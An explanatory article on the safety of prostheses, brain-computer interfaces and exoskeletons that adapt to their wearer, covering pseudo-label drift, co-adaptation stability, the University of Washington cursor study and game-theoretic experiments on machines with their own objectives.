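# Prostheses, brain-computer interfaces and exoskeletons that learn from their wearer: safety when the trainer is also the body at risk

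## What does it mean for a device to learn from the person wearing it?

Some prosthetic limbs, brain-computer interfaces and exoskeletons change their own control rules during use, based on evidence from the wearer (a term that here includes someone with an implant). That evidence may be a muscle signal, a brain signal, how a step went, the energy used in a walk, or a button press that means "better". The teaching signal is whatever the device uses as evidence of how well it performed.

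Designers build devices that learn from the wearer because settings fixed at the factory suit few people for long. Bodies differ, and the same person's signals change from day to day. But the wearer then has to train the device and also notice when the training goes wrong, and is the one who falls if nobody notices.

Suppose a man with a prosthetic hand is holding a cup. Electrodes in the socket record the electrical activity of his forearm muscles, a technique called electromyography (EMG), and an algorithm matches the pattern to "open", "close" or "rest". By late in the day, his skin is damp and one electrode has slipped slightly, so the pattern he makes when he grips is now close to the stored pattern for "open". The fingers loosen, but he squeezes harder and keeps hold of the cup. The algorithm also updates its stored patterns during use. It has no separate record of what he meant to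 do, so it labels the new pattern "open", as it had guessed, and shifts the stored pattern for "open" towards the one he makes when he grips. This makes the next misreading more likely, and after a few more updates the hand opens when he tries to grip.

This particular cup is made up, but the mechanism is well known. Researchers call the reused guess a pseudo-label. The classifier that Campbell, Eddy and colleagues (2024), in *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control*, tested on volunteers keeps an average signal for each gesture and updates it from ten-second batches of data:

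new average = (1 − a) × old average + a × average of the newest batch

Here a is the adaptation rate, which sets how much one update changes the device. The rule follows slow drift in the wearer's muscles if the labels are right, but shifts "open" towards "close" if they are wrong. Campbell and colleagues warn that a device adapting to its own predictions can deteriorate faster than one that does not adapt.

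### The three families of device

A powered prosthesis replaces a missing limb. Many arm prostheses use electrical signals from muscles (EMG) to control a motorised hand, wrist or elbow. The US device database AccessGUDID lists one such controller, Coapt's *COMPLETE CONTROL System Gen2*, as in commercial distribution. Leg prostheses often don't read muscle signals. *User-adaptive control of a magnetorheological prosthetic knee* (Herr and Wilkenfeld, 2003) describes an experimental knee that measures angle, force and torque near the joint and controls how strongly the joint resists bending and straightening. Other knees have a motor that can move the leg.

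A brain-computer interface records brain activity, from the scalp (electroencephalography, EEG) or from implanted electrodes, and turns it into commands for a cursor, a speech or text system, a robotic arm, or the wearer's own muscles through electrical stimulation. Implants have only just reached the market. In March 2026 China's regulator approved one that helps people with quadriplegia grasp with the help of a glove, according to Reuters' *China approves market launch of brain-computer interface medical device in world first* (2026). Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that the device was clinically validated in 32 cases. American implants remain experimental. Neuralink, which has worked with more than 30 participants, received permission in November 2026 to begin a pivotal trial, as Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves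 Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Paradromics, whose implant records individual neurons and translates intended speech into digital text or sound, is still running an early feasibility study.

An exoskeleton fits over an existing limb and adds force to it. Its sensors may measure ground contact, joint angle and sometimes muscle activity. In *Shaping high-performance wearable robots for human motor and sensory reconstruction and enhancement*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish prostheses, which mainly restore a function, from exoskeletons, which mainly enhance one. For safety, the mechanical difference may matter more, because an exoskeleton that incorrectly infers the wearer's intention applies force to a living limb.

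### Decoder, encoder and closed loop

The decoder is the algorithm that turns body signals into device commands. Its counterpart in the wearer is the encoder, the person's own way of turning an intention into muscle or brain activity. The encoder is a habit that changes with practice, and nobody can inspect or edit it directly.

The wearer and the device form a closed loop. Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, describes a simple version at the University of Washington. A participant with electrodes taped to the forearm tries to keep a cursor on a moving target. The decoder converts muscle activity into cursor velocity, and the participant sees where the cursor went and corrects it with the next contraction. The decoder adapts at the same time, which engineers call co-adaptation. This process becomes unstable if the participant and decoder learn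 at badly matched speeds.

Because of this loop between wearer and device, recordings are a poor guide to how the device will perform in use. Engineers often train a decoder on data from people following prompts on a screen, with no device responding to them. Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023), in *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control*, point out that good performance on such data may not carry over to use, because people react to what the device does. A simulation that only generates muscle signals has the same problem, since it cannot show how a person would respond. The virtual user in *Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements* (2026) therefore has to adjust its behaviour to the simulated hand.

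An adaptive decoder cannot compensate for every difficulty the wearer has. Madduri and colleagues cite a study of 168 people new to an EEG interface with an adaptive decoder, in which 22% could not control the interface efficiently, possibly because they could not vary the brain signals the decoder was reading.

### Locked devices, recalibration and online learning

A locked device does not change its algorithm in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar definition for software in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, where a locked model gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. A locked device can still be very responsive. A knee with a fixed rule such as "stiffen as the load rises" will behave differently on stairs and on a pavement without learning anything. Ottobock's *microprocessor knees* page describes the C-Leg as a knee that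 "dynamically adapts" to many situations, but a knee with a fixed rule can do that too. In the C-Leg that Herr and Wilkenfeld described in 2003, a prosthetist (the clinician who fits artificial limbs) programmed the damping levels, and they did not change after the wearer left the clinic. If the wearer then picked up a suitcase, the knee still used settings meant for a lighter load.

With recalibration on request, the device's rule stays fixed between sessions until the wearer chooses to retrain it. To recalibrate the Coapt arm controller, the wearer starts a routine and makes each movement on cue, so the system can match each muscle pattern to a movement. Many controllers then erase the old model, but Coapt's keeps it by default and blends in the new data. Wright and Lock, in *Adaptive EMG Pattern Recognition Reduces Frequency and Improves Quality*, compared the two methods at home with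 five wearers, who spent eight weeks on each without knowing which was active. With blending, three of the five recalibrated less often, by 43% on average, while one recalibrated slightly more often and another nearly twice as often. The study was small, its results were mixed, and Wright and Lock, who are on the manufacturer's staff, call them preliminary. One of the dropouts left mainly because the study had removed the option of adding data for a single movement, so at least one wearer cared a good deal about deciding what to retrain.

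In continuous online learning, the device changes its rule during ordinary use, without being asked. The clearest examples on sale are prosthetic knees. The Icelandic manufacturer Össur says on its product page that its *Rheo Knee* "learns how you move", and Össur (2022) said that its motorised Power Knee learns the wearer's speed and cadence in real time. These marketing claims do not explain the algorithm, but Össur paid for Herr and Wilkenfeld's research, and their prototype shows how such learning can work.

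The prototype's controller uses the time the foot stays on the ground as a measure of walking speed, and sorts steps by that time into 50 slots of 40 milliseconds each. Each slot has its own damping value for the part of the swing in which the knee bends. All the values start at zero, so the knee swings freely at first. If the knee bends past 70 degrees, the controller raises the damping in that slot in proportion to the excess, and if the bend falls short of 70 degrees for 20 steps in a row, it lowers the damping again. The values settle after enough walking at different speeds. This is real learning, but it is narrow, because only the damping values change and the rest of the controller stays as the engineers designed it.

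Decoders that update themselves from muscle or brain signals during use are mostly confined to the laboratory. In *Pre-training, personalization, and self-calibration*, for instance, a neural network groups incoming EMG data into clusters, assigns pseudo-labels to them and retrains itself in the background. The clustering is meant as a safeguard because, as *Posture-invariant myoelectric control with self-calibrating random forests* explains, a model that uses its raw outputs as labels may fall into a loop of learning its own bias.

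The pressure to bring online learning into everyday use is strongest for implants. Malga and Scholp (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics*, report that a decoder calibrated at implantation may keep only 60–70% of its initial accuracy after a year, as scar tissue builds up and electrodes shift relative to the neurons they record. They regard recalibration during use as a clinical requirement. Brain-computer interface work cited by Madduri and colleagues supports them, since updating the decoder during use kept performance consistent across months. A locked decoder, which does not change during use, therefore carries its own risk, and for someone with an implant that risk may be larger than the risk of learning. Regulators have had more practice with locked algorithms. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning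 (AI/ML)-Based Software*, says that the AI/ML-based software the agency had cleared so far was typically locked, though it refers to stand-alone software, not the software inside a limb.

### Where the teaching signal comes from

Explicit signals are judgements that the wearer gives on purpose, by pressing a button or ranking one setting above another. Campbell and colleagues describe earlier work by Pilarski and others in which people trained a robotic arm with arrow keys, rewarding or penalising it as it moved, and had precise control of two joints in under ten minutes. The meaning of an explicit signal is fairly clear, but giving one takes attention, which is hard to spare during a task such as carrying soup.

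Behavioural signals come from what the wearer does or achieves. Pilarski's group also trained the arm with one of these, giving it +1 whenever it was within a region around the target path and −0.5 whenever it was outside. Training took up to 25 minutes. A quick correction can also be a signal, since someone who opens a menu and closes it at once probably did not want it. So can measures of gait, such as symmetry between the legs. All of these signals depend on the device correctly identifying what the wearer was trying to do, which is easy when the goal is a target on a screen but hard in a kitchen.

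Physiological signals come from the body without any deliberate act. They include EMG, EEG, and the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the breath, from which researchers estimate metabolic cost, the energy a person uses for an activity. In human-in-the-loop optimisation, a device tries out settings on the wearer and keeps those that improve the measured response. Xia and colleagues cite an ankle exoskeleton that cut metabolic cost by as much as 37.9% in this way. They also note that each estimate of metabolic cost needs several minutes of breathing data, long sessions tire people, fatigue disturbs EMG, and EEG is noisy. A pseudo-label can be mistaken for a physiological signal because it is derived from one, but the device generates the label itself.

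### A stand-in for what the wearer wants

Wearers want to get downstairs, hold a grandchild, or finish the day without back pain, but the device works by raising or lowering one of these signals, which somebody chose to represent those goals. Artificial intelligence researchers use the term "alignment problem" for the difficulty of making a system pursue what people want and not merely what its designers could measure.

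Herr and Wilkenfeld took their prototype knee's 70-degree target from normal walking, where the knee typically bends no further than that in swing. The choice is sensible, and in their trial with four amputees the knee also gave the early bend under load that absorbs shock in natural walking. But the knee's calculation doesn't include whether a particular wearer would feel steadier at 60 degrees. The trial could not easily have revealed this either, because the researchers also used normal walking as the standard for judging the knee, comparing the amputees' movements with those of twelve people without amputations. Xia and colleagues object more generally that targets drawn from typical gait may not meet the needs of people whose impairments differ.

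Madduri and colleagues largely accept that device and wearer are on the same side. They doubt that the two play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But they add that the two may not be able to share exactly the same goals, because the designer does not know how much weight the wearer gives to performance, exertion and preference.

Many learning systems fit this description, but a wearer is in a different position from an ordinary overseer, such as someone paid to rate a chatbot's answers.

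A wearable device learns from signals produced by the body it is moving, whereas a chatbot's rater has no physical part in how the chatbot works. If an exoskeleton pushes at the wrong moment, the leg tenses to resist, and that tension changes the muscle signal from which the exoskeleton is about to learn. Trial and error is also riskier. Xia and colleagues note that a robot learning this way might apply harmful torque to the person wearing it.

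The device also changes the wearer's body, and not only by injuring it. Madduri and colleagues review experiments in which brain activity reorganised to fit a fixed decoder. Some designers try to produce this effect. *A Human-Machine Joint Learning Framework to Boost Endogenous BCI Training* (2023) describes training that encourages people to produce brain signals the decoder can tell apart more easily. Samuel Burden, one of the leaders of the Washington cursor research, told Gillam that an interface could draw out muscle activity that is otherwise hard to instruct, which might help in rehabilitation. The effect also makes it harder to explain why control improves, since the decoder may have adapted to the person or the person to the decoder. Waggoner (2026) argues in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that how the person adapts cannot, in general,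 be determined from data on the joint system.

Lastly, a wearer halfway down a flight of stairs has to put weight on the knee immediately, without the time a rater has to stop, reread an answer and decide the next day. Taking the device off often doesn't solve the problem. Malga and Scholp write that for someone who depends on a neural implant, a malfunction can bring back paralysis or take away their means of communicating their thoughts. A person who speaks through an implant may have to use its decoder to report that the decoder is faulty.

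## What happens when the wearer and the device learn at the same time?

When a prosthetic hand grips too weakly, the wearer can squeeze harder, or the decoder can raise its gain (the amount of movement it produces for a given signal). Either correction alone would be enough, but if both happen before the next grip, the hand closes too hard, and the wearer and decoder then both correct in the other direction. Whether the grip settles depends on the combined size of the two corrections, and the designer can set only the decoder's.

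### Two learners correcting one error

The simplest model of this problem uses one number for the wearer and one for the device. The encoder, e, is how strongly the wearer's body responds to an intention, and the decoder, d, is how far the device moves for a given body signal. The device's output is then d × e. Madduri's (2024) University of Washington doctoral thesis, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, starts from a model of this kind.

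The numbers that follow are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the output should be 1. The error that both sides reduce is

loss = (1 − de)²

In each round, each side changes its own number in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope. Mathematicians call this gradient descent. If the decoder's adaptation rate is a and the wearer's is b, then

new d = d + 2a × e × (1 − de)

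new e = e + 2b × d × (1 − de)

When d and e are both close to 1, the decoder's step removes a fraction 2a of the remaining error and the wearer's step removes a further 2b. Each round therefore multiplies the error by

1 − 2(a + b)

The error shrinks only if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so the two rates must add up to less than 1.

If the decoder learns alone at a rate of 0.6, with the wearer's e fixed at 1 and d starting at 0.9, the multiplier is −0.2. The output goes from 0.9 to 1.02 and then to 0.996, a slight overshoot that soon disappears. If the wearer also learns at 0.6, and e and d both start at 0.95 so that the output is again about 0.9, the multiplier becomes −1.4. The output then runs 0.90, 1.13, 0.81, 1.22, 0.66, 1.31. The swings eventually stop growing, because the multiplier holds only close to the target, and the output ends up alternating between about 0.53 and 1.30.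 A decoder that passed a bench test at this rate, with recorded signals in place of a person, would fail with a wearer who learned equally fast.

Many other pairs of numbers also give an output of 1. A wearer could make a weak signal (e = 0.5) for a decoder with a high gain (d = 2). Both numbers could also be −1, so that the wearer relaxes a muscle where someone else would tense it. High gain makes the loop more sensitive to the wearer. At d = 2 and e = 0.5 the multiplier is 1 − 2(0.25a + 4b), so the wearer's learning rate has four times the effect it has at a gain of 1. Locking the device therefore does not by itself make the loop stable. A wearer who learns at a rate of 0.3 settles quickly when the decoder's gain is locked at 1, but overshoots by more each time when it is locked at 2.

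These alternative pairs also matter when somebody resets the device. If the reset returns the decoder to a gain of 1, a wearer who has settled at e = 0.5 gets half the expected movement, and one who has settled at e = −1 gets movement in the wrong direction.

All these pairs give the same loss, so d and e can drift together from one pair to another. Madduri classes this case as unstable and adds a penalty to each side's loss: λd² for the decoder, and λe² for the wearer, which represents muscular effort. With λ = ½ and a target of 1, each side gets its own multiplier, 1 − 2a for the decoder and 1 − 2b for the wearer. Two rates of 0.6 now converge, but the pair settles where de = 1 − λ, so the output is only half the target. The smallest λ that stops the swings in this example is just over one sixth, which leaves the output permanently about a sixth below the target.

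The model represents the wearer crudely. It assumes that people learn at a constant rate and can work out which way to change their own signals, which Madduri calls biologically debatable. To relax the second assumption, the thesis also simulated learning by trial and error, in which each side changes its own settings slightly at random and observes only whether its own cost function rose or fell. The simulated pairs still converged when adaptation rates were small.

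### Can co-adaptation beat a good fixed decoder?

If the wearer and the decoder can destabilise each other when both are learning, a designer might prefer to lock the decoder and let only the wearer learn. Researchers disagree about whether this reduces performance.

In *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* (2013), Josh Merel and colleagues treated co-adaptation as a control problem with two controllers. In their simulations, decoding improved as the neural encoding and the decoder both adapted. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2015), Merel, Pianto and colleagues argued that the decoder does not, in principle, need to adapt.

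They argue that how well an interface works depends on the combination of encoder and decoder. Co-adaptation is one way to search the possible pairs, with the wearer improving the encoder and the device improving the decoder in repeated rounds. But a computer could search the same pairs in advance and give the wearer the decoder from the best pair, which would then stay fixed. The wearer would only have to learn the matching encoder, and co-adaptation could at most arrive at the same pair.

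Much depends on the assumptions. In the case that Merel and colleagues solved, the encoding is linear and the decoder is a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines the newest signal with the previous estimate. The designer knows the noise in the signals and what movements to expect. The wearer knows that the aim is to minimise the mean squared error, shares that aim, and can learn the encoder that the computer has chosen. Merel and colleagues also had to limit the strength of the neural signal, because otherwise the best encoder would have neurons firing at unlimited rates. They added a penalty for encoders that require neurons to work together in unfamiliar patterns, since earlier studies suggest that people can't readily learn those patterns.

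They acknowledge that the plan could fail if the search is too hard to compute, or if the designer doesn't know what the wearer is aiming for or can learn. They argue that this lack of knowledge also hurts co-adaptation, because a designer needs the same information to tune an adaptive decoder well. In a simulator, human participants learned to use the precomputed decoders, which performed better, as the theory predicted.

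*Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, arguing that co-adaptation "can indeed outperform learning with a fixed decoder" under assumptions it describes as mild. A countable space is a set of options that could be listed one by one. In the paper's setting, the learner repeatedly chooses an encoder to bring the output close to the intended one, while the decoder adapts.

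The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The later paper compares co-adaptation with "a fixed decoder", while Merel and colleagues compare it with the best fixed decoder. They agree that an arbitrary fixed decoder gives worse results. The remaining dispute is whether a designer can, in practice, find the best decoder, or one close to it, before the wearer has used the device. That may be possible for a cursor task with well-understood signals, but it seems much less likely for someone whose arm muscles were rearranged by surgery.

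The 2015 argument also assumes stationary signals. It concerns long-run performance when the noise and the wearer's limits stay the same, and an ageing implant doesn't meet that condition. It still gives designers a reason to compute as much as they can beforehand, because a decoder that starts close to a good answer needs less correction in use and can use a lower adaptation rate.

### The Washington cursor experiment

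The most direct test of these ideas on people is the University of Washington cursor study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Computational framework to predict and shape human-machine interactions*. Madduri's thesis describes the experiment in detail.

Fourteen volunteers, with an average age of 23 and no known motor disorders, each wore a patch of 64 electrodes on the dominant forearm and used it to make a cursor follow a target that moved unpredictably. Each volunteer did 16 five-minute trials. The decoder started every trial from random numbers, so at first people could barely steer the cursor, and the researchers warned them to expect this.

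About every 20 seconds, the software calculated which decoder would have worked best on the last 20 seconds of data, and blended it with the current one:

new decoder = α × current decoder + (1 − α) × best recent decoder

Each update moved the decoder a quarter of the way to the new solution in the slow condition (α = 0.75) and three quarters of the way in the fast condition (α = 0.25). The researchers also compared a low and a high penalty on the size of the decoder (λ = 100 and λ = 1,000) and two kinds of random starting point, for eight combinations in total.

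Calculating the best recent decoder requires a record of what the person meant to do. Here, that record came from assuming that people always meant to move the cursor towards the target, and everyday use has no equivalent. A decoder fitted to 20 seconds of ordinary use could also lose movement directions the wearer hadn't used in that time.

Tracking improved within trials, more so with the slow decoder. The starting point and the penalty made no significant difference to accuracy. Madduri estimated each person's encoder from the muscle recordings and found that it changed less over a trial when the decoder was fast. Madduri suggests that the fast decoder adapted too quickly for people to keep up.

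That explanation fits the scalar model, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The researchers had no way to estimate people's learning rates in advance, so they varied only the decoder's. The thesis offers a second explanation, that random fluctuations in muscle activity affect a slow decoder less. A decoder that moves three quarters of the way towards a fit on 20 seconds of noisy data would keep changing even if the person learned nothing. The fast decoder also produced only a smaller improvement, not the growing swings of the scalar example.

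The result does not show that slower adaptation is always safer. Madduri points out that many of the best adaptive decoders for implants change rapidly. The people who use them are often experienced, and may learn at a different speed from beginners wearing sensors on their forearms. The rate could be set for each person. A student in the same laboratory tried changing it as people practised, but it is still unclear whether it should rise or fall. A decoder that adapts faster may reach a good solution sooner, while a slower one gives the person something steadier to learn.

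A higher penalty lowered the decoder's gain, as intended. People's estimated effort rose to compensate and the cursor moved more slowly, but the accuracy scores showed neither change. Some people worked harder to keep up the speed, some kept their effort the same and accepted a slower cursor, and others did a bit of both. Madduri sorted them into these groups by eye, so the groups are only suggestive.

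For a worn device, the more important finding may be that changing one number in the software changed how hard people worked without a significant change in how well they tracked the target. A clinic that monitored only task accuracy would have missed the change in effort. The effect might be welcome in rehabilitation, but someone who uses a prosthesis all day could become tired for no apparent reason.

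According to Gillam, Meta Reality Labs Research and the US National Science Foundation funded the study, and Amy Orsborn, one of the two senior researchers, is a scientific adviser to Meta Reality Labs. Meta's wristband for controlling electronic devices also reads muscle signals. Meta's involvement may help explain why the study had healthy people control a cursor, but it is no reason to doubt the measurements.

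### Who did the learning?

In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, the preprint of the study, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues say their framework predicted the outcome of co-adaptation and showed how the interface's properties can shape what people do. Waggoner accepts that the decoder settings changed how the person and the decoder behaved together, but disputes whether the method can isolate the person's own learning.

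The disagreement is about how the researchers estimated the encoder. They took 20 seconds of data and fitted a linear formula that predicts muscle activity from the on-screen target's position and velocity and the cursor's errors in both. They then did the same for the next 20 seconds and took any change in the formula as a sign that the person had adapted.

Waggoner's proof compares two hypothetical people. One always responds in the same way, while the other keeps changing, but within each window the changes cancel out in the sums used to calculate the formula. The fitted formula is identical for both, so the estimates cannot be used to tell which person produced the data. Such hidden changes can occur when the windows are short or when the screen variables tend to move together.

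The opposite mistake is also possible, and may be more common. A person might ignore errors of up to 1 centimetre and push in proportion to anything beyond that. When the cursor is typically 10 centimetres off, the push is 0.9 times the error. Once the decoder has improved and the cursor is typically 2 centimetres off, the push is only 0.5 times the error. A straight-line fit would show a large change in the encoder, although the person's habit has not changed.

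The Washington finding that a fast decoder goes with a smaller change in the encoder is open to this objection, because the decoder's speed also alters what people see on the screen. The objection doesn't as easily explain why people tracked the target better in the second half of the session than in the first, with the same eight decoder settings in both halves. The decoder started each trial from random numbers and carried nothing over from earlier trials, so the improvement probably came from the people. They may have learned to produce better muscle signals, or just become used to the task.

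Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder:

decoder in use = learned decoder + random probe

Because the probes come from outside the loop, the person's behaviour cannot have caused them, so the response to them gives information about the person alone. Waggoner also proposes longer experiments with fewer restarts, and models that explicitly limit how a person's internal state can change. These proposals are not backed by an experiment. On a screen, a probe would be a slight wobble of the cursor, but on a powered knee it would be a small movement the wearer did not ask for. Its size would need a strict limit, and a probe too small to disturb a step might also be too small to detect among the normal noise in muscle signals.

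The same uncertainty affects the most common measure of success, rising accuracy. Merel and colleagues distinguish several ways accuracy can rise. The decoder may have done all the adapting, or the wearer may have learned to use a fixed decoder. Both may have changed but done no better than either could have alone. Or the two together may have reached a result that neither could have reached alone. According to Merel and colleagues, published results hint at this last possibility but are hard to tell apart from the case where one learner would have been enough.

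In the cursor study, for example, the decoder began as random numbers, so accuracy had to rise within a trial if the decoder worked at all. By contrast, when researchers keep both the decoder and the recorded neurons fixed, only the wearer can improve. Madduri reviews such experiments, in which people or animals practised with a stable brain-computer interface and quickly recovered their skill each day. Stable encoding can also develop with an adaptive decoder. In one study Madduri cites, a person who had formed a stable habit for moving a cursor in two dimensions then learned a mouse click without losing control of the movement.

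Whether the wearer has learned matters for safety when the decoder stops adapting, as when a clinic locks it or restores an earlier version. A wearer with a practised skill can rely on it then, but if the decoder did all the adapting, the wearer may have no such skill despite a high accuracy score. The simplest way to find out is to freeze the decoder for a while, under safe conditions, and then try an older one.

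Teaching the wearer directly is hard. Another student in the Washington group showed people a live display of all 64 muscle channels before the cursor task, hoping they would learn which movements produced a usable signal. The display confused them, and they performed worse.

### When the device has a goal of its own

So far both learners have been reducing the same error, apart from their separate penalties for effort. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied what happens when their goals differ. They ran three online experiments with 20 people in each. A participant moved a mouse or a finger from side to side to make a bar on the screen as small as possible. The height of the bar depended on the person's action, h, and on a number chosen by the computer, m, which the person could not see. The computer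 had its own cost, a different formula of the same two numbers:

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

Game theory describes several equilibria, or points where such an interaction can settle. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can lower its own cost by changing its action alone. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side leads by choosing the action that minimizes its own cost given how the other will respond. The table gives the costs at the predicted equilibria, calculated from the formulas of Chasnov and colleagues. The person's cost could in principle fall to zero, but only if the machine cooperated fully.

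| Resting point | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly predicts the other's response | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent at seven different rates. At the slowest rate, its number stayed at −0.2 and the person's best reply was also −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest rate, the machine copied the person's action at once, because copying is its best reply to any action. The person's choice then set both numbers, which made the person the leader, although nobody had told them they could lead. People settled near 0.2, the best point available to them under this rule, so the machine's fast adaptation favoured them.

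This seems to conflict with the cursor study, where the fast decoder did worse. A possible explanation is that the two machines were fast in different ways. The machine that copied the person followed one simple rule throughout, so people could learn how it would respond. The fast cursor decoder replaced most of its rule every 20 seconds, using noisy data. If this is right, wearers benefit from predictable responses, which a device that adjusts quickly may or may not provide.

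The result also raises a problem for the scalar example. If both sides take gradient steps, changing the machine's rate can affect whether they settle but not where. In the experiment, it did change where they settled. Chasnov and colleagues infer that people were finding their best response to whatever rule the machine followed, rather than taking small gradient steps. The scalar model may still describe slower learning over days, but it looks wrong for adjustments people make within seconds.

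In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to it by playing two trials with slightly different rules and measuring how the person's action changed. It then chose the best rule given that response. After ten rounds, the interaction had shifted towards the third row of the table, which improved the person's outcome and worsened the machine's. The shift was statistically clear only in the machine's rule, not in the actions.

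In the third experiment, the machine again ran pairs of trials, now with rules of the form m = L × h and two slightly different values of L. It compared its own cost in the two trials and moved L in the direction that lowered it. Over ten rounds, people's actions moved to the machine's optimum, where m and h are both zero. People's predicted cost rose from 0.080 to 0.096.

People responded correctly to each rule, but the machine selected the rules. The theory predicts that the process ends at the rule m = (5/11) × h. Under that rule, the bar is lowest at h = 0, where the machine's cost is also lowest. The machine doesn't need to estimate what the person wants to select this rule. It needs only its own cost and the ability to try small variations.

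A prosthetic knee that scores each step against a standard gait has its own objective, and it can vary its control rule and keep the changes that improve the score. If the score differs from what the wearer cares about, this process could shift the wearer's gait towards one that scores well, even if no one intends it. The wearer would feel only that each step was the best one available. Chasnov and colleagues conclude that algorithms may need limits when their goals and people's goals diverge.

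Small trials can serve the person equally well. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) gave the person and the machine the same objective but showed its value only to the person, as the size of a circle. The machine had to find the best pair of actions by observing the person's actions.

In the simplest version, each round has two trials. In one, the machine holds its action still and records the person's reply as its new estimate of the best human action. In the other, the machine's action moves with the person's, so the person can pull it towards a better value, which the machine then keeps. For the cost function in this experiment, the formulas predict that the machine's error halves with each round after the first. Eighty people played this version, from eight different starting points, and the machine's estimate converged quickly on the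 right answer, closely matching the simulations. It also converged in three harder versions with 20 people each, in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers.

The two papers use similar methods and differ mainly in whose cost the machine lowers. For a worn device, the algorithm alone cannot settle that choice. Isa and colleagues assume that the person is always minimising the shared cost. The experiments nearly guaranteed this, because the researchers chose the cost, displayed it continuously and told people to make it small.

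A wearer has no such display. Walking with a powered knee involves effort, pain and fear of falling, and how much each matters to the wearer can change over a single staircase. These participants all used a mouse or touchscreen in short trials with no physical risk, where the worst result was a larger shape on the screen. Trying out a bad knee setting could make someone fall. Isa and colleagues propose assisted walking as a next test, because researchers can measure the wearer's energy use and compare the method with existing human-in-the-loop optimisation.

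## What goes wrong when a muscle-controlled prosthesis learns from its own guesses?

The Washington cursor decoder learned from a known target on the screen. A prosthetic hand that keeps learning without interrupting the wearer has no such target, and the easiest substitute is the classifier's own output, which may be wrong.

### From muscle signal to movement

A typical classifier turns muscle activity into movement in four steps. In the system that Campbell and colleagues tested, an armband with eight sensors samples the forearm muscles 200 times a second. The software cuts this stream into overlapping 200-millisecond windows. It reduces each window to a few numbers per sensor, called features, such as the average size of the signal and how often it crosses zero. The classifier then picks the gesture, or class, whose stored pattern best fits those features. The class sets the direction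 of movement, and in many systems the strength of the contraction sets the speed.

The stored patterns come from a calibration session, and the wearer's signals soon drift away from them. In the earlier example of the cup, damp skin and a slipped electrode changed the signal. Raising the arm also changes it, because different muscles are working, and so does muscle fatigue. And people contract their muscles a little differently in daily use than they did when following the prompts.

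*Recognition and Label-Free Adaptation Across Recording Sessions in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding* (Odeyemi and Zhang, 2026) measured the loss in recordings from ten people with intact arms, who removed the electrodes and put them back on another day. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard classifier's score fell from 0.86 within a session to 0.54 in the later one, and a modern neural network's fell from 0.98 to 0.69. Such errors matter to wearers. *Approaches for retraining sEMG classifiers for upper-limb prostheses* lists unexpected movements among the reasons people abandon their devices.

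### Why a confidence threshold gives little protection

A common safeguard is to learn only from guesses the classifier is confident about, but it can be confident about a wrong guess. Suppose one feature separates two gestures. "Open" averages 0, "close" averages 10, and both have a standard deviation of 2, so the boundary lies at 5. Then an electrode slips, and the wearer's attempts to close the hand produce a value of 3. The classifier gives "open" a probability of 99.3%, because 3 is much nearer to 0 than to 10. If the prosthesis learns from every guess above 99%, it will learn from this wrong one.

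Suppose each update moves the stored average for "open" a tenth of the way towards the new data. After ten batches of these misread grips, the average reaches about 1.95 and the boundary moves to 5.98. A grip at 5.5, which the classifier would have read correctly before these updates, now opens the hand. The classifier's confidence in its original mistake has risen to 99.7%. Genuine openings in the same batches would move the average part of the way back.

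The probability measures how much better one stored gesture fits than the others, so it can't show that the stored gestures are out of date. In *Stable myoelectric control of a hand prosthesis using non-linear incremental learning*, Gijsberts, Bohra and colleagues (2014) warn that self-training is particularly likely to reinforce its mistakes after abrupt changes. They cite an earlier comparison in which self-training prevented deterioration less well than learning from correct labels did.

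### Taking the labels from the task

Campbell and colleagues tried to get better labels from the task itself. Their 32 volunteers played a game, using hand and wrist gestures to steer a crosshair over planets. Since everyone was trying to reach the planet, the software could use the result of each movement to check the classifier's label. The label was probably right if the crosshair moved closer and probably wrong if it moved away, in which case the software replaced it with a direction that would have helped. If two directions would have helped, it chose the one whose stored pattern was closer to the new signal.

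The software updated each gesture's average by the rule given earlier, and its spread in a similar way. The size of the update, a, depended on how much data the gesture already had:

a = 0.1 × new windows / (old windows + 0.1 × new windows)

The static adaptation rate of 0.1 means that each new window counts a tenth as much as an old one. A batch as large as all the data before it moves the average 9% of the way to the new data, and a batch a tenth that size moves it 1%. Updates therefore shrink as data accumulates, which limits the harm from a later bad batch but also slows recovery from an electrode shift.

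In the first scenario, 11 people gave the classifier only one second of training data per gesture and then played for two minutes. In the second, 21 people calibrated it properly, rotated the armband by 45 degrees, and played for five minutes. After each play session, the researchers froze the classifier and gave the players a separate pointing test. The test's main score was throughput, which combines speed and difficulty and is measured in bits per second.

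| Source of labels | Throughput after little training data | Accuracy after electrode shift | People who recovered control after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.24 | 48% | – |
| Classifier's own confident guesses | 0.35 | 45% | 5 of 21 |
| Movements towards the target | 0.43 | 63% | 14 of 21 |
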